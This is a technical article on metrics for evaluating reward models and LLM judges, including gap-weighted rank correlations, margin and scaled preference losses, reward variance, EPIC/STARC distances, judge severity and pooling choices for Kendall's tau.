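In *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, Bhamidipati and Pal proposed a generalized Kendall distance that uses the spacing between scores as well as their order. They show that it is equivalent to comparing two sets of scores after combining each with a further set. Intuitively, adding other scores can easily overturn a narrow lead but seldom a wide one. They wanted to compare two scoring methods, so their distance uses the spacing in both sets. W uses only the consensus gaps, so a model gets the same penalty whether it scores C above B by 0.01 points or by 3 points.

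In 2015, Ning Gao and Douglas Oard introduced a coefficient that combines gap weights with tau-AP's emphasis on the top of the list. A simple version divides each true score gap by the consensus rank of the better response in the pair, which gives penalties of 0.014 for P, 0.056 for Q and 0.004 for R. Of the measures applied to the example so far, only this one and NDCG rank Q's error as the most serious, followed by P's at the top of the list and R's at the bottom, and NDCG separates the three much less.

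### Training losses that use the strength of a preference

The same principle can guide the training of a reward model. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses only the direction of each preference. If the chosen response currently leads the rejected one by Δ points, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

regular loss = −log σ(Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Some datasets also record how strong each preference is. Wang and colleagues' annotators could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gives a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. There are two simple ways to use it:

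margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δ)

Hugo Touvron and colleagues introduced the margin loss for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. This loss requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by more when the preference is stronger. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which has the same effect as training the reward model on a pair m times. The table gives the loss for one pair when the reward model is wrong by one point and when it is right by one point.

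| | Wrong by 1 point | Right by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin, slightly better | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Margin, much better | 4.02 | 2.13 |
| Scaled, slightly better | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Scaled, much better | 3.94 | 0.94 |

Both losses penalize a wrong order more heavily when the preference is strong. They differ more when the order is already right. For a strong preference, the margin loss is still 2.13 when the preferred response leads by one point, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until the lead is well above 3. This makes sense only if the reward model's scores should use the same units as the strength labels, which the scaled loss does not require.

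The scaled loss is closely related to the weighted reversed-pair penalty. That penalty is poorly suited to ordinary training because a small change in the scores usually reverses no pair, which gives the training algorithm no direction to move in. The scaled loss avoids this problem because it changes smoothly with the scores. Divided by log 2 (about 0.69), it is at least m for a reversed pair and at least 0 for a correct one. Its total is therefore an upper limit on the summed strengths of the reversed pairs, and reducing the loss lowers that limit. Yu and colleagues could use a penalty directly because they trained their model with reinforcement learning, which needs only a number for each output.

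Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 preference pairs. They also repeated the comparison with models that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. These are the overall scores on RewardBench:

| Starting point | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

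The scaled loss improved on the regular one by 1.2 points from one starting point and 1.0 from the other. Both gains are small, but seeing them from two starting points makes chance a less likely explanation. The gains were also uneven across subjects. From the first starting point, the score on difficult chat prompts rose from 80.3 to 83.5, while the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0.

RewardBench doesn't weight pairs by the strength of the preference, so the scaled loss improved ordinary agreement. The improvement can't be explained by the test using the same weights as the training. This result doesn't establish whether W is a good way to compare finished reward models.

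### Do equal gaps mean equal differences in quality?

W assigns the same loss to a gap of 1 anywhere on the scale. This is reasonable for FaceAge, because a year is the same length at any age. It is less clearly reasonable for quality ratings. In the prompt for Yu and colleagues' reward model, a score of 4 means the response has "minor limitations" and a score of 2 means it has "key omissions", while a score of 1 can mean that it contradicts the principle it was meant to follow. The steps from 5 to 4 and from 2 to 1 are both one point, but a user might consider the second much more serious.

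Adding a constant to all the consensus scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves W unchanged. Other changes of scale can reverse a comparison between models even though they keep every response in the same order. Suppose four responses beat a fixed reference answer 99%, 95%, 60% and 50% of the time. Two common and defensible choices for the consensus scores are these win rates themselves and the Bradley–Terry scores log(p / (1 − p)), which are 4.60, 2.94, 0.41 and 0.

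| | Model that swaps the best two | Model that swaps the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| W with win rates | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| W with Bradley–Terry scores | 0.101 | 0.025 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first model looks better with win rates because the best two responses differ by only 4 percentage points. It looks worse with Bradley–Terry scores, where moving from 95% to 99% counts as a large improvement because it cuts losses by four-fifths. Which scale is right depends on what a developer wants to gain from a better response.

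The main drawback of moving from ranks to gaps is that the result depends on the quality scale. Tau treats all pairs alike, which is also a questionable assumption about their importance, but it doesn't change when someone relabels the scale. Researchers who report W can check how much their result depends on the scale by recalculating it with one or two reasonable alternative scales. If the same model comes out best each time, the choice of scale matters little.

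### Wide gaps carry most of the weight

In the five-response example, four of the ten pairs compare a very good response (A or B) with a poor one (D or E). Their gaps add up to 13.6, or 65% of the total. These should be the easiest pairs to judge, so nearly any competent model will correctly order the pairs that carry most of the weight.

A model that ranks the responses C, B, A, E, D puts the middling response first, swaps the best two and swaps the worst two. It orders only six of the ten pairs correctly, so its tau is 0.2. But its weighted accuracy is 82% and its gap-weighted tau is 0.63, because all four reversed pairs have fairly small gaps. In best-of-five selection, the model would pick C and lose 1.8 points, so its weighted accuracy would be a poor description of its performance for anyone using it that way.

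Because easy pairs dominate, good models also look more alike. P and Q have weighted accuracies of 99.0% and 92.3%, but Q's penalty is about eight times P's. Reporting W itself makes this difference easier to see. On the Passage data, RankCentrality's ordinary error rate was 16% higher than CrowdBT's (34.8% against 30.0%), and its weighted error rate was 19% higher (28.7% against 24.0%). Weighting therefore slightly increased the relative difference between the two methods, although it slightly reduced the difference in percentage points.

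A second remedy is to leave responses as bad as D and E out of the test if the policy that will use the reward model rarely produces them. That leaves A, B and C, with gaps of 0.2, 1.8 and 1.6. P's W rises from 0.010 to 0.056 and Q's from 0.077 to 0.44. Q's error now makes up nearly half of the total possible penalty, which better reflects how Q would affect a policy that produces only middling and very good responses.

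### Errors in the consensus scores and the case for small weights

An error in a consensus score affects ordinary tau only if it changes the order, but it can change W substantially even when the order stays the same. Suppose the scores in the five-response example are averages from five judges, and one of them misreads D and gives it a 5 instead of a 1. D's average rises from 1.4 to 2.2, which is still above E and below C. The consensus order is the same, so R's tau stays at 0.8. But the gap between D and E grows from 0.2 to 1.0, and R's W rises about fivefold, from 0.010 to 0.052. In RABench the consensus scores come from a single judge, so averaging can't reduce the effect of such a mistake.

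Random error also gives weight to pairs that should have none. If two responses are equally good and each consensus score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured gap will average about 0.34, which is larger than the A–B gap in the example. The direction of this gap is random, so any model, however good, has a 50% chance of being penalized for reversing it.

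But this problem is worse with tau, which gives an accidental gap of 0.34 the same weight as a reliable gap of 3. W gives the smaller gap about a ninth as much weight. Small gaps are usually the least reliable, so weighting them less reduces the influence of noise. If the consensus scores in the example behaved like Bradley–Terry scores, a new judge would agree with the consensus order 55% of the time for A and B, 83% for B and C, and 97% for A and E. Weighting small gaps less also fits Brocai and Becker's finding that errors on close pairs do little harm to a final ranking.

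Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they prepared their data. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. The result was 0 for 22% of pairs, usually because the annotators disagreed about which response was slightly better, and the team excluded these pairs from training as too uncertain. Irrelevant factors may also affect weak preferences more than strong ones. Annotators preferred the second response they saw in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of that difference came from "slightly better" judgements (18.5% against 14.8%). The order of presentation may have caused this difference, although Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

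If reliability is the reason for the weights, we can use it to set them. Let p be the probability that a new judge agrees with the consensus about a pair. A model will agree with that judge with probability p if it orders the pair correctly and 1 − p if it reverses it. Reversing the pair therefore lowers expected agreement by 2p − 1, which we use as the pair's weight. With the Bradley–Terry probabilities above, the weights are 0.10 for A–B, 0.66 for B–C and 0.95 for A–E. They grow almost in proportion to the gap when it is small and level off when it is large. With these weights, P's penalty is 0.015 and Q's is 0.099, and the four pairs with the widest gaps account for 56% of the total weight instead of 65%.

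The size of a gap is only a rough guide to its reliability. Suppose five judges all give response Y a 3. In one case they give X scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, and in another they give it 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. X averages 3.4 both times, so W gives the pair a weight of 0.4. But nobody in the first panel prefers Y, while two judges in the second strongly prefer it. In related work on search engines, Ben Carterette proposed a distance between rankings in 2009 that accounts for how the systems' results vary together across queries. A developer who has the individual judges' scores can do something similar by estimating p from their votes, using more judges for close pairs. A developer who has only the averages can't tell whether a small gap reflects a weak but dependable preference that all the judges share or a disagreement that happens to leave one response slightly ahead.

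## Should the scores match as well as the order?

Model S does perfectly on both Kendall's tau and the weighted reversed-pair penalty, although its scores are bunched together. It is ideal for a developer who keeps only the best response to each prompt, but the bunching makes it useless for one who keeps every response that scores at least 4.

### Comparing two sets of scores

The simplest comparison uses the mean and the standard deviation. The mean shows whether a model's scores are high or low overall, and the standard deviation shows how spread out they are. The consensus scores in the five-response example have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.52. S has almost the same mean, 3.02, but a standard deviation of only 0.014.

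Two sets of scores can have the same mean and spread but different shapes, so some measures compare the whole distribution. The **Wasserstein distance** is the average distance that the scores in one set would have to move to become the other set. If both sets have n scores, we sort each from highest to lowest and compare them place by place:

W₁ = (1/n) × Σ |i-th highest model score − i-th highest consensus score|

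The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares how often each score occurs. If p and q are the shares of responses with a given score in the two sets, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no score in common. Decimal scores rarely match exactly, so researchers have to group them into bands first. The divergence ignores how far apart the bands are. If the consensus gives every response a 5, a model that gives them all a 4 and a model that gives them all a 1 both have a divergence of 1, although their Wasserstein distances from the consensus are 1 and 4.

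**Partial credit** compares the scores response by response and gives more credit the closer each one is to its true value. Yu and colleagues include it in their training reward because it gives the model more to learn from than a rule that rewards only exact matches. They don't print a formula, but a simple version for a scale from 1 to 5 is

partial credit = 1 − (average absolute error) / 4

| | Q | S | T | U |
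|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.80 | 1 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Mean (consensus 3.00) | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Standard deviation (consensus 1.52) | 1.52 | 0.014 | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, scores rounded | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

Shuffling a model's scores among the responses doesn't change any of the distribution measures, which is why T gets perfect values on them. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that a model scores good responses higher than bad ones. Partial credit does depend on which response got which score, and T ranks last on it.

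One weakness of partial credit is that it rewards caution. A model that gave all five responses a 3 would score 0.66, the same as S, while one that used the five consensus values in random order would average only 0.58. Training on partial credit alone could therefore teach an uncertain model to stay near the middle of the scale. A term for the distribution counteracts this by penalizing scores that bunch together, so the two terms are more useful in combination.

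Squared errors show more exactly what is wrong with a set of scores. If r is Pearson's correlation between the model's scores and the consensus scores, then

mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of standard deviations) × (1 − r)

The first two terms measure the mismatch in level and spread, and the third measures how badly the scores fit the individual responses. S has a mean squared error of 2.28, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. T's error is 9.28, and all of it comes from the third. If we shift and rescale S's scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the consensus, its error falls to 0.16. T already has the right mean and standard deviation, so the same adjustment leaves its error at 9.28.

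### When the scale matters

Scores matter most clearly when developers use a fixed threshold. If they keep every response that scores at least 4, they keep A and B under both the consensus scores and model U's. They keep nothing under S's scores, and the two worst responses under T's.

Scale also matters when developers average the scores of several judges, because a judge with widely spread scores has more influence. Averaging S with T gives 2.12 for A, 2.22 for B, 3.01 for C, 3.81 for D and 3.90 for E. These averages rank the responses exactly as T does, although S ranked every response correctly. If we first divide each model's scores by their standard deviation, the two sets of scores nearly cancel out.

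Averages over prompts have a similar weakness, because a prompt where the scores differ by several points counts for more than one where they differ by a tenth of a point. If two systems answered different prompts, the comparison may also depend on which prompts happen to receive high scores.

In reinforcement learning, the scale of raw rewards affects how far the policy moves from its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective:

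average reward − λ × KL(policy, initial policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the initial odds of one response against another by exp(score difference / λ), so multiplying all the rewards by 10 has the same effect on it as dividing λ by 10. With λ = 0.05, S's scores would raise the odds of A against E by a factor of only 2.2. The consensus scores would raise them by a factor of about 10³¹, although training would normally stop long before that.

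### When only the order or the relative gaps matter

The scale of the scores has no effect on best-of-n selection. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-n with any policy, however small the gaps between scores.

The scale of the scores also stops mattering when a training algorithm standardizes rewards within each group of responses. Common versions of group relative policy optimization subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation, so multiplying all of S's scores by 100 would not change the result. The consensus scores for A to E become 1.18, 1.05, 0, −1.05 and −1.18, and S's become 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. S would therefore train the policy in much the same direction as the consensus, but would reinforce B somewhat less.

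However, if the responses were equally good and S's differences of 0.01 were noise, dividing by the standard deviation would turn that noise into full-sized rewards.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero

A Bradley–Terry model's predictions stay the same if we add a constant to all its scores for one prompt. The constant can differ between prompts, so the training data can't determine where zero should be for any of them.

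These arbitrary offsets can greatly change the variance of the scores. Suppose two models each score two responses to each of two prompts. The first model gives scores of 1 and 0 on both prompts. The second gives 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 11 and 10 on the second. Both predict the same choices, but the variance over all four scores is 0.25 for the first model and 25.25 for the second. Within each prompt, the variance is 0.25 for both models.

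Even the variance within a prompt isn't always comparable between models, because the size of the gaps depends on the training labels. If 60% of people prefer X to Y and the data include every vote, the loss is smallest when X leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the data record only the majority's choice, a larger lead always lowers the loss, so the final gap depends on how long training lasts and on anything that limits the scores.

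Razin and colleagues dealt with both problems before comparing models. They added a small term to the loss to keep the scores centred. They then sampled ten responses from the initial policy for each of 500 prompts, and shifted and scaled each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all 5,000 responses.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the reward provides little training signal for favoring one over another.

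Their main theorem sets a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. With everything else fixed, the limit is proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward. The proof shows that when variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of each training step) is small and can't grow quickly. If responses A to E were equally likely, the consensus scores would have a variance of 2.32 and S's scores a variance of 0.0002, so the lower limit on training time would be about 23 times as high for S. The actual difference in training time could be larger or smaller, because the theorem gives only a lower limit for each set of scores.

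Another theorem shows that accuracy can't make up for low variance. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The accurate model gives almost equal scores to every likely response. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single excellent response and a low score to everything else, and it can rank nearly every other pair wrongly. This proof assumes a simplified policy in which training can adjust the probability of each response separately. Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

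To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The share of pairs that came from the policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, varied between the five models, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth model was a copy of ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. This kept the order but almost removed the differences between scores on those prompts.

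| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened copy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Even training directly on ArmoRM was slower at first than training on one of the imperfect models. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall as the policy exploited their mistakes. The accurate models also achieved a given true reward with less change to the policy.

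In this experiment, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch (a fixed amount of training) was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative value for accuracy comes partly from including the flattened copy, which was built to be accurate and slow. In other experiments, the correlation with variance fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, and to 0.26 when that policy's initial fine-tuning used the same data as the reward models. In the last case, the five trained models had very similar variances, so variance could explain less of the difference in gains. Each correlation is based on only a few reward models.

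Razin and colleagues scaled each model's scores to have a total variance of 1 over all prompts, so a model's reward variance is roughly the share of its total variance that lies within prompts. A Bradley–Terry model whose arbitrary offsets differ widely between prompts would have a low share even if it separated responses well. To check whether this affected their results, they repeated the experiment with the 1-billion-parameter policy, this time scaling each model by its typical spread within a prompt, and report that the pattern persisted. This scaling made average variance equal for all the models, so average variance alone can't explain the remaining differences. For the flattened copy, a likely reason is that half its prompts still gave almost no signal.

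Most of these runs used RLOO, an algorithm that in its basic form doesn't divide rewards by their spread within each group. Razin and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimization, but only with publicly available reward models. The experiments therefore don't show whether the flattened copy would be as slow if rewards were standardized separately for each prompt.

High variance isn't enough either. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every initial policy and the lowest score on RewardBench (65.4). It produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in the true reward. The reward model that produced the largest true gain depended on the initial policy, and a single ranking for all policies can't reflect that.

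Multiplying the scores by a constant is a poor way to raise the variance, because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient. It didn't change the results in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to produce wider margins between responses, as the margin loss used for Llama 2 does, but leave open which method is best.

### Strict and lenient judges

A judge's strictness, or severity, can matter a great deal when scores decide who passes an exam. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is a pre-registered audit in which 12 language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below it. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding or subtracting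 a constant from a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with the human scores. Correlation therefore can't be used to detect a difference in strictness.

Human raters' average scores can be much closer together. On four sets of English essays, the averages of two trained raters differed by 1% of the scale or less, while those of the strictest and most lenient language models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of a large panel of models with a single pair of humans exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models.

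Sunkavalli then applied a pass mark of 600 to the Brazilian essays. Of all the essays, 56% passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges. Removing the judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed, so the judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays. Removing an offset corrects the level of the scores but not the judge's disagreements with people about particular essays.

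Changing the model version can also shift the level of the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched versions between two exams could mistake the drop for a real decline in essay quality.

Severity had no demonstrated effect on comparisons between judges. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half the essays and removed them from its scores on the other half. He then ranked the judges by quadratically weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller effects. It examined the ranking of judges rather than essays because subtracting the same number from all of a judge's scores can't change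 how that judge ranks the essays.

A single offset isn't always the right correction, because the judges' error can vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is regression to the mean, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated by chance. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by using one human rater to group them and the other to measure the judges' errors. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they didn't on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth.

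Wang (2026) also reports compression in *ERRORQUAKE*, a study of how serious language models' factual errors are. Human raters and LLM judges ranked 15 models similarly on an index of error severity, with a Spearman's rho of 0.89. But among models with similar error rates, human scoring separated 85 pairs by severity, while LLM scoring separated only 31. Wang attributes the difference to LLM judges compressing the severe end of the scale. This evidence is weak because people scored only about 35 responses from each of the 15 models, while the pair counts cover 21 models.

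### Matching the distribution of human answers

Distribution measures are more informative when they compare the ratings that several people gave to one response. In the earlier example, one panel gave a response scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, and another gave it 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both averages are 3.4, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 1.6. A judge that predicted the first set when people gave the second would have the right consensus score but fail to show that people seriously disagreed. This comparison would also detect T's error of giving the right scores to the wrong responses, because it is made separately for each response.

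Qiu and colleagues use a target of this kind to train a model's answers to questions, rather than a judge's scores. Their method, SoftEdit, starts from the share p of people who gave each answer and reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where q is the model's probability of giving each answer. The divergence is zero when the model gives every answer as often as people do. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone gave. To show how closely two distributions match, they use 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which always stays between 0 and 1.

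Qiu and colleagues argue that training on only one answer to such a question makes the model overconfident, because raising that answer's probability lowers the others. This overconfidence can then spread to similar questions. They also find that closely related questions can have very different distributions of human answers, so a distribution learned from one question may be wrong for another. A judge would have the same problem if it learned how divided people were about one response and applied this to similar responses.

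### EPIC and STARC

Directly measuring the difference between scores can be badly misleading if only their relative sizes matter. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves its values far from the originals but doesn't change which policies are better. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

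EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced, avoids this. It applies to reinforcement learning in general, where a system takes a series of actions and a reward function R scores each step from state s to state s′. One reward function can differ from another by *potential shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on future rewards. The added amounts largely cancel over a series of steps, so shaping never changes which policy is best. EPIC first converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the Pearson distance, √((1 − r)/2), which stays the same if either function is shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number.

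If a language model's response to a prompt is treated as a single step, shaping just adds a constant for that prompt. In the five-response example, the Pearson distance from the consensus is 0.03 for U, 0.04 for P and R, 0.13 for S, 0.33 for Q and 1, the maximum, for T. S is no longer penalized for its narrow range.

S has a nonzero distance because its relative gaps are wrong. Wrong gaps affect choices between policies even when the order of the responses is perfect. A policy that always gives B averages 4.6 under the consensus scores, while one that gives A and C equally often averages 3.9. Both average 3.03 under S's scores.

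Gleave and colleagues prove that if a system learns the best policy for one reward function, the loss according to the other, called regret, is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between the two functions. The constant depends on how well the test data cover the situations the trained policies will encounter. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's standard form requires evaluating a learned reward function on steps outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

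STARC, by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that also takes into account which states each action leads to. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. It gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC gives neither limit on this scale, because its guarantee depends on the overall size of the reward function, and part of that size may not affect what a policy can earn.

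In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two reward functions that differed only by shaping, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the expected order of distance from the original.

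## How do pooling and chance change a reported value?

The measures so far compare responses to a single prompt, but a published value usually covers hundreds or thousands of prompts. Researchers combine the prompts in different ways, so "Kendall's tau" can mean different things in different papers. The value also depends on which responses and systems the test includes, on chance, and on what researchers do when a judge returns no score.

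### Three values with one name

Suppose several systems answer the same prompts, and a judge and the consensus both score every answer. There are three common ways to calculate tau:

- *Prompt-level tau* compares the answers to one prompt at a time, then averages the results over the prompts.
- *Pooled tau* puts all the scores in one list and compares every pair, including answers to different prompts.
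- *System-level tau* averages each system's scores over the prompts, then compares the two rankings of systems.

In this invented example, systems X, Y and Z answer three prompts and get marks out of 20. Each cell lists the marks for X, Y and Z in that order.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt-level tau | Pooled tau | System-level tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18, 17, 16 | 12, 11, 10 | 6, 5, 4 | | | |
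| Judge F | 6, 5, 4 | 12, 11, 10 | 18, 17, 16 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Judge G | 16, 17, 18 | 10, 11, 12 | 4, 5, 6 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Judge H | 20, 17, 14 | 10, 11, 12 | 4, 5, 6 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

F orders the answers to every prompt correctly but gives its highest scores on the prompt with the worst answers. G gives higher scores on prompts with better answers but always ranks the three systems backwards. H reverses the order on two prompts by narrow margins but gets it right on the other by wide margins, so its averages still put X first and Z last. F would be the best of the three for best-of-n selection, although it has the lowest pooled tau.

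Pooled tau can hide errors within prompts because most of its pairs compare answers to different prompts. That is true of 27 of the 36 pairs here, and the proportion is much higher in real tests. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, pooling all 18,000 translations would produce about 162 million pairs, of which only about 120,000 compare translations of the same sentence. Pooled tau is especially hard to interpret for a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores for different prompts have no common zero.

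Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used pooled tau to tune a system that picks a different jury of LLM judges for each text. For ratings of summary completeness, they merged three collections of summaries and looked for the settings with the highest tau over the combined data. A jury could get a high tau by rating summaries from a better collection above those from a worse one, even if it couldn't correctly rank two summaries of the same text.

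Pooling makes results more repeatable. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) split sets of human and automatic scores in half at random 1,000 times and checked whether both halves ranked the automatic metrics in the same order. Pooled correlations gave the most consistent rankings, followed by prompt-level and then system-level correlations. But a repeatable measure can still give a high score for the wrong ability, as pooled tau does with judge G.

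The annual machine translation competition usually compared translations of the same sentence, but it used pooling in 2021. In 2022 it used both methods, along with another that compares one system's scores on different sentences and averages the results over the systems. The label "system-level" can also be unclear. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that an official system-level measure in 2024 and 2025 used the scores of individual sentences to calculate how statistically reliable each difference between two systems was.

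### Weak on pairs, strong on systems

In Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the same judges have both a pairwise accuracy and a system-level tau. The data are 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 language models, each with a vote from a Chatbot Arena user. Accuracy leaves out human ties. For system-level tau, the researchers used each judge's choices to rank the 20 models, then compared this ranking with the human one. These are some of the results:

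| Judge or reward model | Pairwise accuracy | System-level tau |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of LLM judges | 68.6% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 0.88 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.7% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 |

The nine most accurate entries in the full results matched 66% to 69% of votes and had a system-level tau of 0.82 to 0.91. Without ties, that accuracy would convert to a tau of only 0.32 to 0.38. The judges also rank differently under the two measures. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all 29 entries, but it put only 15 of the 190 pairs of language models in the wrong order. InternLM2-7B-Reward was more accurate on individual votes but put 41 pairs in the wrong order.

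A judge can rank systems well despite many mistakes if the mistakes cancel out. Suppose people prefer system X's answer to system Y's 60% of the time, and a judge has a 57% chance of matching any given vote. The judge will choose X in 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 51.4% of comparisons. The lead is small, but with enough comparisons the judge will still rank X above Y.

Mistakes that favour particular systems don't cancel. NaiveVerbosityModel, which appears to score longer responses higher, was more accurate than the Skywork model but had a far lower system-level tau. Favouring length helps every system that writes long answers, on prompt after prompt. On only the pairs where people had chosen the shorter response, Frick and colleagues found that its accuracy was 6.1% and its tau was −0.95.

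In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether newer judges rank systems well even when they often disagree with individual votes. Five judges compared responses from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, each with a human vote. Agreement with the votes was low for all five judges (Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30). System-level tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The median was 0.67, although Han and Kim had predicted it would be above 0.8.

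More data would probably not have made Luna, the weakest judge, agree reliably with people. Han and Kim tested 23 pairs of systems where people clearly preferred one system. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched that preference on 22 pairs with samples of only 25 verdicts. Luna did not reliably match it on 16 pairs at any sample size they tested, up to 100 verdicts. These results measure agreement with Arena voters, so they don't show that Haiku's verdicts were more correct than those of the larger Claude models, which had a tau of 0.67.

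### Easy comparisons raise the value

Adding very weak systems to a test raises tau because almost any judge can tell them from the good ones. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) shows this with 75 search systems that both people and an LLM judge had evaluated. Tau was 0.89 for all 75 systems and 0.84 without the 15 weakest, but 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15.

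We can work out where the first drop comes from. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and 900 of these compare one of the weakest 15 with one of the other 60. Suppose the judge orders all 900 correctly and has a tau of 0.84 within each group. The overall tau is then

(900 + 0.84 × 1,875) / 2,775 = 0.89

which matches the published value. The judge could therefore have scored 0.89 without being any better at the difficult comparisons than its 0.84 suggests.

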